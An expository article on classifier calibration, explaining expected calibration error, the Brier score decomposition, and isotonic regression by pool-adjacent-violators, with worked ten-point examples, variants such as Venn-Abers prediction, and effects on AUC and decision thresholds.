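# Post-hoc calibration by isotonic regression and the expected calibration error

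## Calibrated probabilities and how miscalibration is scored

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, positive and negative, such as spam and ordinary mail or tumour and healthy tissue. Many classifiers give each case a *score* between 0 and 1, which people read as the probability that the case is positive. The scores are *calibrated* when they match the observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the emails that a calibrated spam filter scores at 0.7 are spam. Many trained models are not calibrated. Post-hoc calibration corrects their scores with little computation by fitting a function that turns them into better probabilities, without changing the model. Isotonic regression is one of the oldest and most widely used ways to fit that function, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is the measure researchers most often use to judge the result.

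The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song et al., 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 in which Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. It rained after 7 of the 31 forecasts between 20 and 29%, which is about right, and after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49%, a little more often than forecast. This kind of check requires many forecasts and can't be applied to a single one.

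Formally, let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the label (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and $f(X)$ the score. The classifier is calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X) = s] = s \quad \text{for every score } s.$$

Because $Y$ is 0 or 1, the left-hand side is the fraction of positives among the cases that receive score $s$. Plotting this fraction against $s$ gives the *true calibration curve*, which is the diagonal for a calibrated model. The scores are too high where the curve runs below the diagonal and too low where it runs above. One model can have both errors, and Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, give the example of a model that outputs 0.6 where the true frequency is 0.5 and 0.9 where it is 0.99.

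Calibration only concerns groups of cases that share a score. If half the patients with a score of 0.3 have a true risk of 0.1 and the other half have a true risk of 0.5, the score is perfectly calibrated for the group, even though it doesn't match any patient's true risk.

Calibration matters most when somebody has to act on the predicted probability. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the best rule is to act only when the probability exceeds 4/(4+1) = 0.8, and this rule works only if events given a probability of 0.8 happen 80% of the time. Zadrozny and Elkan (2001), in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, studied a charity that paid 68 cents for each letter asking for a donation. A letter to someone who would give 20 dollars is worth sending if the probability of a donation exceeds 3.4%, but for someone who would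 give 2 dollars, the probability must exceed 34%. Because the threshold differs from person to person, ranking people by how likely they are to give isn't enough to decide who should get a letter.

### Good ranking without calibration, and the reverse

In a group of 100 patients, 50 are ill. A model that scores every ill patient 0.52 and every healthy patient 0.51 ranks them perfectly, but its probabilities are badly calibrated because all the patients scored 0.52 are ill and none of those scored 0.51 are. A model that scores all 100 patients 0.50 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish ill patients from healthy ones.

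Real classifiers can also rank cases well but give bad probabilities. Zadrozny and Elkan point to naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the input features as independent of each other within each class. Real features tend to be positively correlated, so naive Bayes in effect counts the same evidence several times and pushes its scores toward 0 and 1, though it still tends to rank cases correctly. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015), in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, give an example from simulated data using a support vector machine, whose raw output is a distance from a boundary between the classes. The area under its ROC curve (the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative) was 1.00 on 1,000 test cases, but its ECE was 0.14. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE to 0.00 and left the area at 1.00.

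### Expected calibration error

The *population ECE* is the average gap between the score and the true frequency at that score:

$$\mathrm{ECE}(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\lvert \mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)] - f(X) \rvert\,\big].$$

Berta, Bach and Jordan (2024) call the expected calibration error (ECE) "calibration error" in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*. It is the average vertical distance between the true calibration curve and the diagonal, weighted by how often each score occurs. The model that scored ill patients 0.52 and healthy ones 0.51 is off by 0.48 on half its cases and by 0.51 on the other half, so its ECE is 0.495. The constant model has an ECE of zero.

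Nobody can compute the population ECE directly from a test set. Scores are usually continuous, so nearly every score in the set occurs once, and the "frequency of positives" at that score is then a single label, 0 or 1. The usual way round this is to group the test cases into $B$ bins by score and compare averages. With $n$ test cases, $n_b$ of them in bin $b$, and with $\bar y_b$ and $\bar s_b$ for the mean label and mean score in the bin, the *binned ECE* is

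$$\widehat{\mathrm{ECE}} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar y_b - \bar s_b \rvert.$$

Here is the calculation for 100 invented test cases in three bins of equal width.

| Bin | Cases | Positives | Mean label | Mean score | Gap | Gap × share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 50 | 8 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.030 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.060 |

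The last column sums to a binned ECE of 0.10. The highest bin contributes 60% of that with 30% of the cases. The absolute value discards the direction of each gap. In this table, low scores are too low and high scores are too high, the usual pattern of an overconfident model. Analysts therefore tend to also plot the mean labels against the mean scores in a reliability diagram. Some also report the maximum calibration error, which is the largest single gap and equals 0.20 in the table.

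Silva Filho and colleagues prefer to call the binned figure the *estimated* calibration error, but most papers use "ECE" for both this estimate and the true expected calibration error. The two can differ a good deal, because the estimate changes with the number and placement of the bins.

A second ambiguity is which probability goes into the formula. The version above compares the probability of the positive class with the frequency of positives. The version most common for neural networks compares *confidence*, the probability of the model's top-ranked class, with accuracy. The two can differ even with only two classes. Suppose a model gives half its cases a score of 0.8, of which 70% are positive, and the other half a score of 0.2, of which 10% are positive. It overstates the probability of the positive class by 0.1 in both halves, so its positive-class ECE is 0.1. Its confidence is 80%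 in every case, and its accuracy is 70% in one half and 90% in the other, which averages to 80%, so its top-class ECE is zero. The top-class ECE would therefore hide the error from anyone who acts on the probability of the positive class, such as the probability of a tumour.

With more than two classes, the two versions measure different things. On a toy problem with 30 cases and three classes, Silva Filho and colleagues get an expected calibration error of 0.187 for the probability of class 1 and 0.212 for confidence, using the same predictions and the same five bins.

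### Brier score, log loss and refinement

Probabilities can also be scored with two measures that are older than ECE. For a score $s$ and a label $y$, the *Brier score* is $(s-y)^2$ and the *log loss* is $-[\,y\log s + (1-y)\log(1-s)\,]$, each averaged over the test cases. (Brier's original 1950 version sums over both classes, which doubles the number.) Lower is better for both. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does, and a single positive case with a score of exactly 0 makes it infinite.

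Both are *proper scores*: their expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability. For the Brier score this takes one line. If a case is positive with probability $q$, the expected score of reporting $s$ is

$$q(1-s)^2 + (1-q)s^2 = (s-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

and only the first term depends on $s$, so the best report is $s = q$.

The same algebra splits the Brier score of a whole model into two parts. Write $C = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)]$ for the true frequency at the model's score. Then

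$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-Y)^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-C)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[C(1-C)\big]}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

The Brier score splits into a calibration part and a refinement part. The calibration part averages the squared gap between the score and the true frequency, whereas population ECE averages the absolute gap. The refinement part is the loss that would remain if the scores were perfectly recalibrated, and it is small when the scores separate positives from negatives well. Log loss splits the same way, but its calibration part uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the squared gap. In an example from Silva Filho and colleagues with ten cases and three classes, the Brier score of 0.71 splits into 0.19 for calibration and 0.52 for refinement, and the log loss of 1.12 splits into 0.29 and 0.83.

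If all cases in a bin share the same score, the Brier score for the three-bin table is 0.194, of which 0.014 is calibration and 0.180 is refinement. A model that gives every case the overall frequency of positives, 0.38, has a calibration part of zero, an ECE of zero, and a Brier score of 0.38 × 0.62 = 0.236. This model does not distinguish between cases, but ECE ranks it above the overconfident model in the table. The Brier score ranks the overconfident model higher, which is the better ranking for most purposes.

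A proper score such as the Brier score reflects both calibration and separation, so a low value does not by itself show that a model is calibrated. It is more useful for comparing repairs of a single model. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues argue in *CalArena* that a function applied to the model's scores can only merge or relabel them, so it can never reduce the refinement part of the expected Brier score, which reflects separation. If the expected Brier score falls after the repair, calibration must have improved.

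### Repairing the scores after training

Post-hoc calibration keeps a trained model $f$ fixed and fits a second function $g$, the *calibration map*, so that $g(f(X))$ is closer to calibrated than $f(X)$. Fitting $g$ requires only scores and labels, not the inputs or the model's weights, so the method works with any classifier that outputs a score. The map is fitted on a *calibration set* of labelled cases that were not used to train the model. This set is usually much smaller than the training set, so the map has to be simple. The calibration set also has to come from the same population as the future cases, or the map will correct the wrong errors.

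Fitting the calibration map on the model's own training data would save labels, but a flexible model scores its training cases unrealistically well. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2012), in *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, explain the extreme case with boosted trees, which add up many decision trees, each trained to fix the mistakes of those before it. Such a model can separate its training data completely, scoring every negative case below every positive one. The non-decreasing function that best fits those labels is then a step from 0 to 1 at the boundary. It fits the training labels without error, but on new cases it outputs only 0s and 1s, even when the two classes are almost equally likely.

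Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana avoided this with three-fold cross-validation. They split the labelled data into three parts, scored each part with a model trained on the other two, and fitted the map on the pooled scores. Zadrozny and Elkan recommended separate subsets for training and calibration with most learning methods, but judged them unnecessary for naive Bayes, where they fitted both the model and its calibration on the full training set.

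Two common alternatives to isotonic regression are parametric, meaning that they fix the shape of the map in advance and fit one or two numbers. Let $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ be the logistic function and $z = \log\frac{s}{1-s}$ the log-odds, or *logit*, of the score $s$.

John Platt proposed *Platt scaling* in 1999 for support vector machines. It uses the map $g(s) = \sigma(az + b)$, where $z$ may also be the raw output of a model that gives no probabilities. The slope $a$ and shift $b$ minimise log loss on the calibration set.

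*Temperature scaling* drops the shift and uses $g(s) = \sigma(z/T)$, where the single parameter $T > 0$ is again chosen to minimise log loss. A $T$ above 1 pulls the probabilities toward 0.5. The multiclass version divides every class's logit by the same $T$, so the top class never changes.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the calibration map never decreases. Among such maps, it finds the one with the lowest squared error using the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which merges neighbouring cases that are out of order.

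### How the methods and the measure came into use

Zadrozny and Elkan's 2001 work on charity donation data shows why calibration became a machine learning problem. About 5% of the 95,412 people in the training set had donated. A standard decision tree, pruned for accuracy, shrank to a single leaf that classified everyone as a non-donor. It was 95% accurate but no help in deciding whom to write to. For naive Bayes, they used histogram binning, which meant sorting the training cases by score, dividing them into ten bins of equal size and replacing each score with the fraction of positives in its bin. The following year, in *Transforming classifier scores into accurate multiclass probability estimates*, Zadrozny and Elkan (2002) proposed isotonic regression for calibrating any classifier that ranks its cases, using an algorithm that Ayer and colleagues had published in 1955. They also extended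 calibration to many classes by combining calibrated two-class estimates.

More than a decade later, Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014) defined ECE in *Binary Classifier Calibration* as a sum over ten bins of the gap between the fraction of positives and the mean predicted probability. They also defined the maximum calibration error. Their 2015 paper on Bayesian binning, which later authors usually cite, repeated the definition of ECE. Both papers concern two-class problems and the probability of the positive class.

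*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made ECE a standard measure for neural networks, but changed it to a top-class version with 15 bins of equal width. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found in 2005 that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues found that this no longer held. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, an old five-layer network had an ECE of 4.85% and a modern 110-layer one had 16.53%. They did not claim to have shown the cause, but their training curves suggest that once a large network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by growing more confident. In one run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on the same test images got worse. Their remedy was temperature scaling, which they believed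 nobody had used for calibration before.

Top-class ECE with 15 bins has been a common measure of miscalibration ever since. *CalArena*, a 2026 benchmark of nearly 2,000 experiments by Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, still reports it for multiclass tasks but uses the improvement in Brier score as its main measure.

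## How isotonic regression fits a calibration map

To fit the calibration map, put the $n$ calibration examples in order of score, $s_1 < \dots < s_n$, with labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Isotonic regression chooses the map $m$ that solves

$$\min_{m}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(y_i - m(s_i)\big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(s_1) \le m(s_2) \le \dots \le m(s_n).$$

Examples with the same score are combined into a single point with their mean label. Dividing the sum of squared errors by $n$ gives the Brier score, so the solution has the lowest Brier score on the calibration set of any map that never decreases. The analyst does not have to choose a slope, temperature or number of bins. Without the order constraint, the best map would return each example's own label.

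Wüthrich and Ziegel (2023), in *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio*, cite an older theorem that isotonic regression has the same solution under every loss in the Bregman family, which includes squared error and log loss. Fitting with squared error therefore also minimises log loss on the calibration set, as Platt scaling does within its narrower family of maps.

### Pooling adjacent violators

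The standard way to compute the solution is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm (PAV):

1. Give every example its own block, with its label as the block's value.
2. Moving up from the lowest score, find the first block whose value exceeds that of the next block. Merge the two and give the new block the mean label of all its examples.
3. If the new block is still out of order with a neighbour, merge again.
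4. Stop when the values never fall.

Take ten calibration examples with the scores and labels in this table. PAV needs three merges.

| Score | Label | After merge 1 | After merge 2 | After merge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
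| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of squared errors | 0 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 1.167 |

The first violation is at 0.20 and 0.30, where the label drops from 1 to 0, so the two examples merge at 1/2. The next label, 0, is below 1/2, so the example at 0.40 joins them and the value drops to 1/3. The label at 0.55 is 1, which is in order, but the one at 0.60 is 0, so these two merge at 1/2. That is between the neighboring values, 1/3 and 1, so PAV stops. The last row shows the error added by the order constraint. PAV starts from a perfect fit, and each merge increases the error. The final error of 1.167 over ten examples is a Brier score of 0.117, compared with 0.155 for the original scores.

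Suppose two neighbours have labels 1 and 0, in that order, and a map gives them values $a < b$ in $[0, 1]$. Since $a < 1$ and $b > 0$, moving $a$ up or $b$ down slightly reduces the squared error and keeps the order, so the map isn't optimal. The best map must therefore merge the pair by giving both the same value, and the constant with the smallest squared error is the mean of their labels. The pair then behaves like a single example with twice the weight, and the same argument applies to the next violation.

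There is also an explicit formula for the solution. Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026), in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*, use it in this form:

$$m(s_i) = \min_{\ell \ge i}\ \max_{k \le i}\ \bar y_{k:\ell},$$

where $\bar y_{k:\ell}$ is the mean label of examples $k$ to $\ell$. Take the fourth example, with score 0.30. For each possible right end $\ell$, find the left end $k$ that gives the highest mean. If the run ends at the fourth example, the highest mean is 1/2, from the run 1, 0. If it ends at the fifth, the highest is 1/3, from 1, 0, 0. Longer runs give 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 4/7 and 5/8. The smallest of these is 1/3, which is the value in the table. The formula is handy in proofs but slow to compute, whereas PAV takes time proportional to $n$ once somebody has sorted the scores.

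This calculation uses only the order of the scores. If the ten scores were replaced, in the same order, by the numbers 1 to 10 or by the raw outputs of a support vector machine, the fitted values would be the same.

### Why the fit is perfectly calibrated on its own data

Each block's value is the mean label of its examples. In the ten-point example, the map outputs 1/3 for three examples, one of them positive, and 1/2 for two examples, one of them positive. At every output, the frequency of positives equals the output, so the ECE on the calibration set is zero. It is still zero when the outputs are binned, because each bin contains whole blocks and so its mean label equals its mean output.

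The ECE on these ten examples would be zero after refitting to any labels, even coin flips. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*, prove that a method has this property, which they call in-sample calibration, exactly when it divides the inputs into bins and outputs the mean label of each. Some useless methods do this too, such as outputting 0.5 for all ten examples, since five of them are positive, or returning each example's own label. We therefore can't judge isotonic regression by its ECE on the calibration set.

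The Brier score on the calibration set is nearly as unhelpful. Leaving the scores unchanged is itself a non-decreasing map, so the best non-decreasing map can't have a higher Brier score. The drop from 0.155 to 0.117 therefore doesn't show that the scores needed recalibrating. The five scores below 0.5 average 0.21, and one of those five examples is positive. The five above 0.5 average 0.74, and four are positive. So with two bins, the ECE of the original scores was only 0.035. Judging the calibration map requires labelled examples that were not used to train the model or fit the map.

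### New scores

The squared error involves only the scores in the calibration set, so it fixes the map only at those scores. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the fitted values are unique but the fitted function is not. Suppose a new case has a score of 0.70, and the nearest calibration scores are 0.60, with a fitted value of 1/2, and 0.75, with a fitted value of 1. Any output from 1/2 to 1 for the new case keeps the map non-decreasing.

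Published methods use at least four rules to fill the gap:

- Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel extend the fit as a step function that holds its value until the next calibration score. This gives 0.50.
- For prediction, Wüthrich and Ziegel take the midpoint of the two neighbouring values, which is 0.75.
- Linear interpolation gives $0.5 + \frac{0.70-0.60}{0.75-0.60} \times 0.5 = 0.83$.
- Copying the value of the nearest calibration score, here 0.75, gives 1.0.

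Someone who acts only above a probability of 0.8 would act under two of these rules but not the other two. But the rules disagree only in the gaps between blocks, which in the example are 0.10 to 0.20, 0.40 to 0.55 and 0.60 to 0.75. With thousands of calibration examples, I would expect few new scores to fall in such gaps.

The *IsotonicRegression* class in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, predicts by linear interpolation. Berta and colleagues used it in *CalArena*, so their results for isotonic regression describe the interpolated version. The main theorem of Rossellini and colleagues about new data covers a slightly different version, in which each new score takes the value of some block, as under the nearest-score rule. Interpolation also produces values between those of neighboring blocks, which are not the mean label of any block.

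The map also needs a rule for scores outside the range of the calibration set, which in the example are those below 0.05 or above 0.95. By default, scikit-learn returns "not a number" for these scores, which can surprise anyone who fits the map on a small calibration set. Its "clip" option returns the value at the nearest end, so 0.97 becomes 1 and 0.02 becomes 0. A third option raises an error. The machine learning package H2O also has a clip option, and the code example in its *out of bounds* documentation fits on the middle 90% of the data and clips the rest.

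### Comparison with histogram binning

In histogram binning, which Zadrozny and Elkan used on naive Bayes scores, the analyst fixes the number of bins and a rule for their edges, usually equal width or equal numbers of examples. Isotonic regression instead sets the edges from the labels and the order constraint.

The ten-point example shows how much the fixed choice of bins can matter. Ten bins of equal width, a common default, put exactly one example in each bin. The map then returns the labels, so a new case with a score of 0.25 gets a probability of 1 while one with a score of 0.35 gets 0. Two bins of five examples give sensible but coarse values of 0.2 and 0.8, and the Brier score on the ten points rises slightly, from 0.155 to 0.160. Isotonic regression gives four distinct values. If a bin is empty, the implementation in *CalArena* uses the overall frequency of positives.

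An isotonic fit tends to have fewer blocks when the data are noisier, because noisier labels violate the order more often and cause more merging. Wüthrich and Ziegel prove that this holds on average when the outcomes are an increasing trend plus noise. In their illustration with 100 points, the fit had 46 blocks at a noise level of 2 and 13 at a noise level of 20, with the same underlying random draws.

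In *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*, Berta, Bach and Jordan compared this behaviour with binning that has no order constraint. They trained a logistic regression on two classes of Covertype, a data set of forest cover types, and recalibrated it with more and more bins. Without the constraint, finer bins eventually caused overfitting, and test log loss got worse. With the constraint, the splitting stopped by itself near the lowest test log loss. This example illustrates the mechanism, but one model on one data set doesn't establish how often it works.

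The order constraint makes the fit worse if the true calibration curve falls over some range of scores. Isotonic regression can only fit a constant block over that range, whereas histogram binning can fit the decrease.

### Centred isotonic regression

The flat blocks are a problem for people who believe the true curve rises everywhere. *Centered Isotonic Regression* (Oron and Flournoy, 2017) describes this problem in dose-response studies, where a few groups of patients each receive a different dose and researchers want to find the dose at which, say, 30% respond. If the fitted curve is flat at 30%, every dose in a range has that fitted response rate.

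Their solution keeps the block values from PAV but shrinks each block to a single point at the average of its scores and draws straight lines between the points. In the ten-point example, the block of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 becomes one point at 0.30 with value 1/3, and the block of 0.55 and 0.60 becomes one at 0.575 with value 1/2. The outputs for 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, which were all 1/3, are now 0.17, 0.33 and 0.39.

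Oron and Flournoy leave blocks with a value of 0 or 1 as they are, since no probability can go beyond those limits, so the examples at 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 all keep the value 1. A new score of 0.70 then lies between 0.575 and 0.75 and gets 0.86. The formula for the method in *CalArena* has no such exception. Taken literally, it shrinks the top block to a point at 0.85, and the same score gets 0.73.

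Suppose the true response rate rises from one dose to the next, but the observed rate falls. Oron and Flournoy argue that, in that case, at least one of the two observations is biased, and a flat stretch removes only part of the bias because the true rates still differ. A suitable weighted average of the two observations, placed at the same weighted average of the two doses, removes the bias relative to a straight line between the true rates. The ideal weights depend on the unknown true rates. Weighting by the number of patients, as the method does, comes close when the rate changes slowly or is near 0.5, but it makes the estimates too low near 0 and too high near 1.

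Centred isotonic regression lacks the averaging property, since most of its outputs are not the mean label of any group. Losing the zero ECE on the calibration set does no harm, but guarantees that depend on block means no longer apply.

### Venn-Abers prediction

A single fitted probability also doesn't show how many examples it is based on. In *Venn-Abers Predictors*, Vovk and Petej (2012) proposed a version of isotonic regression that outputs two probabilities for each new case. The method adds the new case to the calibration set with the label 0, fits isotonic regression and takes the fitted value at the new case as $p_0$. It then does the same with the label 1 to get $p_1$.

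Giving the new score of 0.70 the label 0 extends the violation at 0.55 and 0.60, so the labels 1, 0, 0 merge into a block with value 1/3, and $p_0 = 1/3$. Giving it the label 1 puts it in order with the 1s above it, so $p_1 = 1$. The resulting pair, (1/3, 1), has a wide gap because ten examples provide little information about a score of 0.70.

The in-sample property leads to a guarantee for the new case. One of the two fits used the new case's true label, and that fit is an ordinary isotonic regression on eleven cases, with zero calibration error across all eleven. If the eleven cases come independently from the same distribution, the new case is statistically no different from the other ten, so the probability from that fit is perfectly calibrated. Vovk and Petej prove this for any number of examples and any distribution. But nobody knows in advance which of the two probabilities came from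 that fit.

The guarantee therefore helps only when $p_0$ and $p_1$ are close. A method that ignores the scores can satisfy it, because with $k$ positives among $l$ examples, the pair $k/(l+1)$ and $(k+1)/(l+1)$ always contains a calibrated probability. If the new case joins a block of 99 calibration examples and the edges of the block don't move, the two values differ by 1/100. More generally, van der Laan and Alaa (2025), in *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction*, argue that the pair converges to a single point as the calibration set grows, because one extra example barely changes a large isotonic fit.

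Many uses need a single number. The usual formula is

$$p = \frac{p_1}{1 - p_0 + p_1},$$

which gives 0.60 for the pair (1/3, 1). It makes the extra log loss the same for both labels, where "extra" means relative to having reported $p_1$ for a positive case or $p_0$ for a negative one. The same reasoning with squared error leads to the formula in *Random Forest Calibration* (2025),

$$p = \frac{p_0+p_1}{2} + (p_1-p_0)\left(\frac12 - \frac{p_0+p_1}{2}\right),$$

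which gives 0.56. Both lie below the midpoint of 0.67, closer to 1/2. The theorem covers the pair and not the merged number, and Vovk and Petej advise keeping the pair because its width is information about uncertainty.

The original method also retrains the classifier for each new case and each trial label. In *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity*, Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015) describe an inductive version that keeps the trained model fixed and uses a separate calibration set, as other post-hoc methods do. After some preparation, each new case takes time proportional to the logarithm of the size of the calibration set, so the two fits per case are practical.

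Trying every possible label works for binary outcomes because there are only two. For numerical outcomes such as insurance claims, Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel first build an interval that probably contains the outcome, then fit isotonic regression once with each end of the interval as the label. Two fits are enough because raising one label never lowers a fitted value. Petej and Vovk (2026) developed a similar extension at the same time in *Inductive Venn–Abers and related regressors*.

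## Ranking, extreme values and assumptions of the isotonic fit

An isotonic map never reverses the order of two scores, but it can give both the same value. In the ten-point example, ten different scores become four values: 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1. The points at 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 all get 1/3, so the recalibrated probabilities alone don't show which of the three the model ranked highest.

### Ties and the ROC curve

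The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the share of positive–negative pairs that the scores order correctly, with a tie counting as half. The example has five positives and five negatives, so there are 25 pairs. The original scores order 21 of them correctly, for an AUC of 0.84. The positive at 0.20 ranks below the negatives at 0.30, 0.40 and 0.60, and the positive at 0.55 ranks below the negative at 0.60. Isotonic regression turns three of these four wrong pairs into ties and leaves the correctly ordered pairs unchanged. This adds 1.5 pairs, so the AUC rises to 22.5/25 = 0.90. Software that counts ties as wrong would report 0.84 before and after the fit.

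Isotonic regression can't lower the AUC on the calibration set. If you split a PAV block at any score, the lower-scored part has a mean label at least as high as the upper-scored part. Otherwise, moving their fitted values slightly apart would reduce the squared error without breaking the order. The original scores therefore ordered at most half of the positive-negative pairs in a block correctly. The fit ties these pairs, and the AUC counts each tie as exactly half correct.

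The same thing is visible on the ROC curve, which plots the share of positives above each threshold against the share of negatives above it. Lowering the threshold past a block with fitted value $v$ adds a straight segment with slope

$$\frac{v}{1-v}\cdot\frac{n_-}{n_+},$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positives and negatives in the calibration set. Fitted values fall as the threshold falls, so each segment is flatter than the one before it and the curve has no dents. In the example, the curve goes straight up to (0, 0.6) and then through (0.2, 0.8) and (0.6, 1) to (1, 1), with slopes of 1, 1/2 and 0. The original curve passes through the same corners but dips below the lines between them. Berta, Bach and Jordan prove in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* that the new curve is always the convex hull of the old one, the outline of a string stretched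 over the top of it.

The original curve has eleven points and the new one has five. The six that disappear were never the best choice on these data, because whatever false alarms and misses cost, the lowest-cost threshold is at a corner of the hull. As a shortcut, *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013) runs PAV to find the corners, which are few, and computes the lowest achievable cost from those alone. In *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules*, Brümmer and du Preez (2013) prove the stronger result that, on the calibration set, no other non-decreasing map does better than the isotonic fit on any regular proper score, including non-convex ones such as the cost of yes-or-no decisions at any fixed threshold.

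None of this automatically holds for new data. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) fits PAV to the true labels of a speaker recognition test to get an ideal reference for that same test, and notes that PAV fitted to separate development data would no longer be optimal.

Isotonic regression can lower the AUC on new data. If the true calibration curve is strictly increasing, the model's population ROC curve is already concave, and every tie the fit creates replaces part of that curve with a straight line beneath it. For example, suppose that 20 of 100 new cases with a score of 0.20 are positive, as are 40 of 100 with a score of 0.40. The original scores have an AUC of 0.62 on these 200 cases, but the AUC falls to 0.50 if one block covers both scores.

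In that case, the dents in the calibration set's ROC curve are noise, and so is the gain from removing them. *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model* (2013) explicitly assumes that any dent is chance variation from too few counts, and uses PAV to smooth it out. Under this assumption, the rise from 0.84 to 0.90 in the ten-point example is not evidence that the ranking improved.

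Brümmer and du Preez discuss the concern that flat stretches lose information, and point out that adding an arbitrarily small, strictly increasing function to the fit removes them. Adding one millionth of the original score, for example, barely changes the probabilities but breaks every tie in the model's own order, which makes the AUC exactly that of the original model. For their own speaker recognition work, they preferred strictly increasing parametric maps and used PAV as a benchmark for them.

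### Decisions at a fixed threshold

Recalibration can change decisions made at a fixed cut-off even when it preserves the ranking. Suppose a screening model, trained on equal numbers of ill and healthy people, gives a score of 0.6 to a group of patients of whom 15% are ill. Isotonic regression maps 0.6 to about 0.15. A rule that flags scores of 0.5 or above would flag these patients before recalibration but not after. In the ten-point example, a cut-off of 0.8 flags two examples before recalibration and three after.

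Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, prove that for any non-decreasing map, each threshold on the new values selects the same cases as some threshold on the old scores, though the two thresholds usually differ. They conclude that the ROC curve and AUC stay the same up to the handling of ties. However, some thresholds on the old scores have no equivalent on the new values. An original threshold of 0.25 separates the examples at 0.20 and 0.30, but no threshold on the recalibrated values can, because both examples now have the same value. The handling of ties also changed the AUC by 0.06 in the example.

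Whether the changed decisions are better depends on where the cut-off came from. Gao, Parameswaran and Peng (2017), in *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting*, prove that when a calibrated score is the only information, the best rule is the cut-off set by how bad each error is, such as 0.8 when a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss. Someone who chose 0.5 because the two errors are equally bad should keep it and accept the new decisions, but someone who chose it because it worked well on the uncalibrated scores has to choose again. Measures computed at a fixed cut-off, such as accuracy or the Dice score of a segmented scan, can therefore rise or fall on new data.

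Small blocks can also have values that exactly equal the cut-off, because those values are simple fractions. In the example, the rule "at least 0.5" flags five recalibrated examples and the rule "above 0.5" flags three.

Ties also affect the refinement part of the Brier score. A strictly increasing map gives every score its own output, so the true frequency of positives at each output is the same as before and refinement doesn't change. Berta and colleagues make this point in *CalArena* for any one-to-one map. If a map merges two equally common scores with true frequencies $q_1$ and $q_2$, the refinement part for those cases rises by

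$$\frac{(q_1-q_2)^2}{4}.$$

For the 200 cases above, this loss is $0.2^2/4 = 0.01$, which is small compared with the drop in AUC from 0.62 to 0.50. Merging loses nothing if the two true frequencies are equal, but an analyst doesn't know them. Among non-decreasing maps, only strictly increasing ones guarantee that refinement stays the same.

### Fitted values of exactly 0 and 1

The smallest and largest fitted values are usually exactly 0 and 1. This follows from the min-max formula. For each right end $\ell$, the formula finds the highest mean label $\bar y_{k:\ell}$ of any run from $k$ to $\ell$ that contains the example, and then it takes the smallest of these. For the highest-scored example, $\ell$ can only be $n$, so the formula becomes

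$$m(s_n) = \max_{k \le n}\ \bar y_{k:n}.$$

If the highest-scored example is positive, the run that contains only that example has a mean of 1, and no mean can be higher, so $m(s_n) = 1$. If it is negative, every run ending there contains a 0, so $m(s_n) < 1$. For the lowest-scored example, $k$ can only be 1 and $m(s_1) = \min_{\ell}\, \bar y_{1:\ell}$, which is exactly 0 whenever that example is negative. These results hold for any calibration set size, but they assume distinct scores. If several examples share the top score, $m(s_n) = 1$ only when all of them are positive.

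The block with value 1 contains every positive that scores above the highest-scored negative. If 95% of cases near the top are positive, that block holds about 19 examples on average, whether the calibration set has a thousand examples or a million. The map therefore assigns a probability of 1 based on so few examples, although the true frequency there is 0.95.

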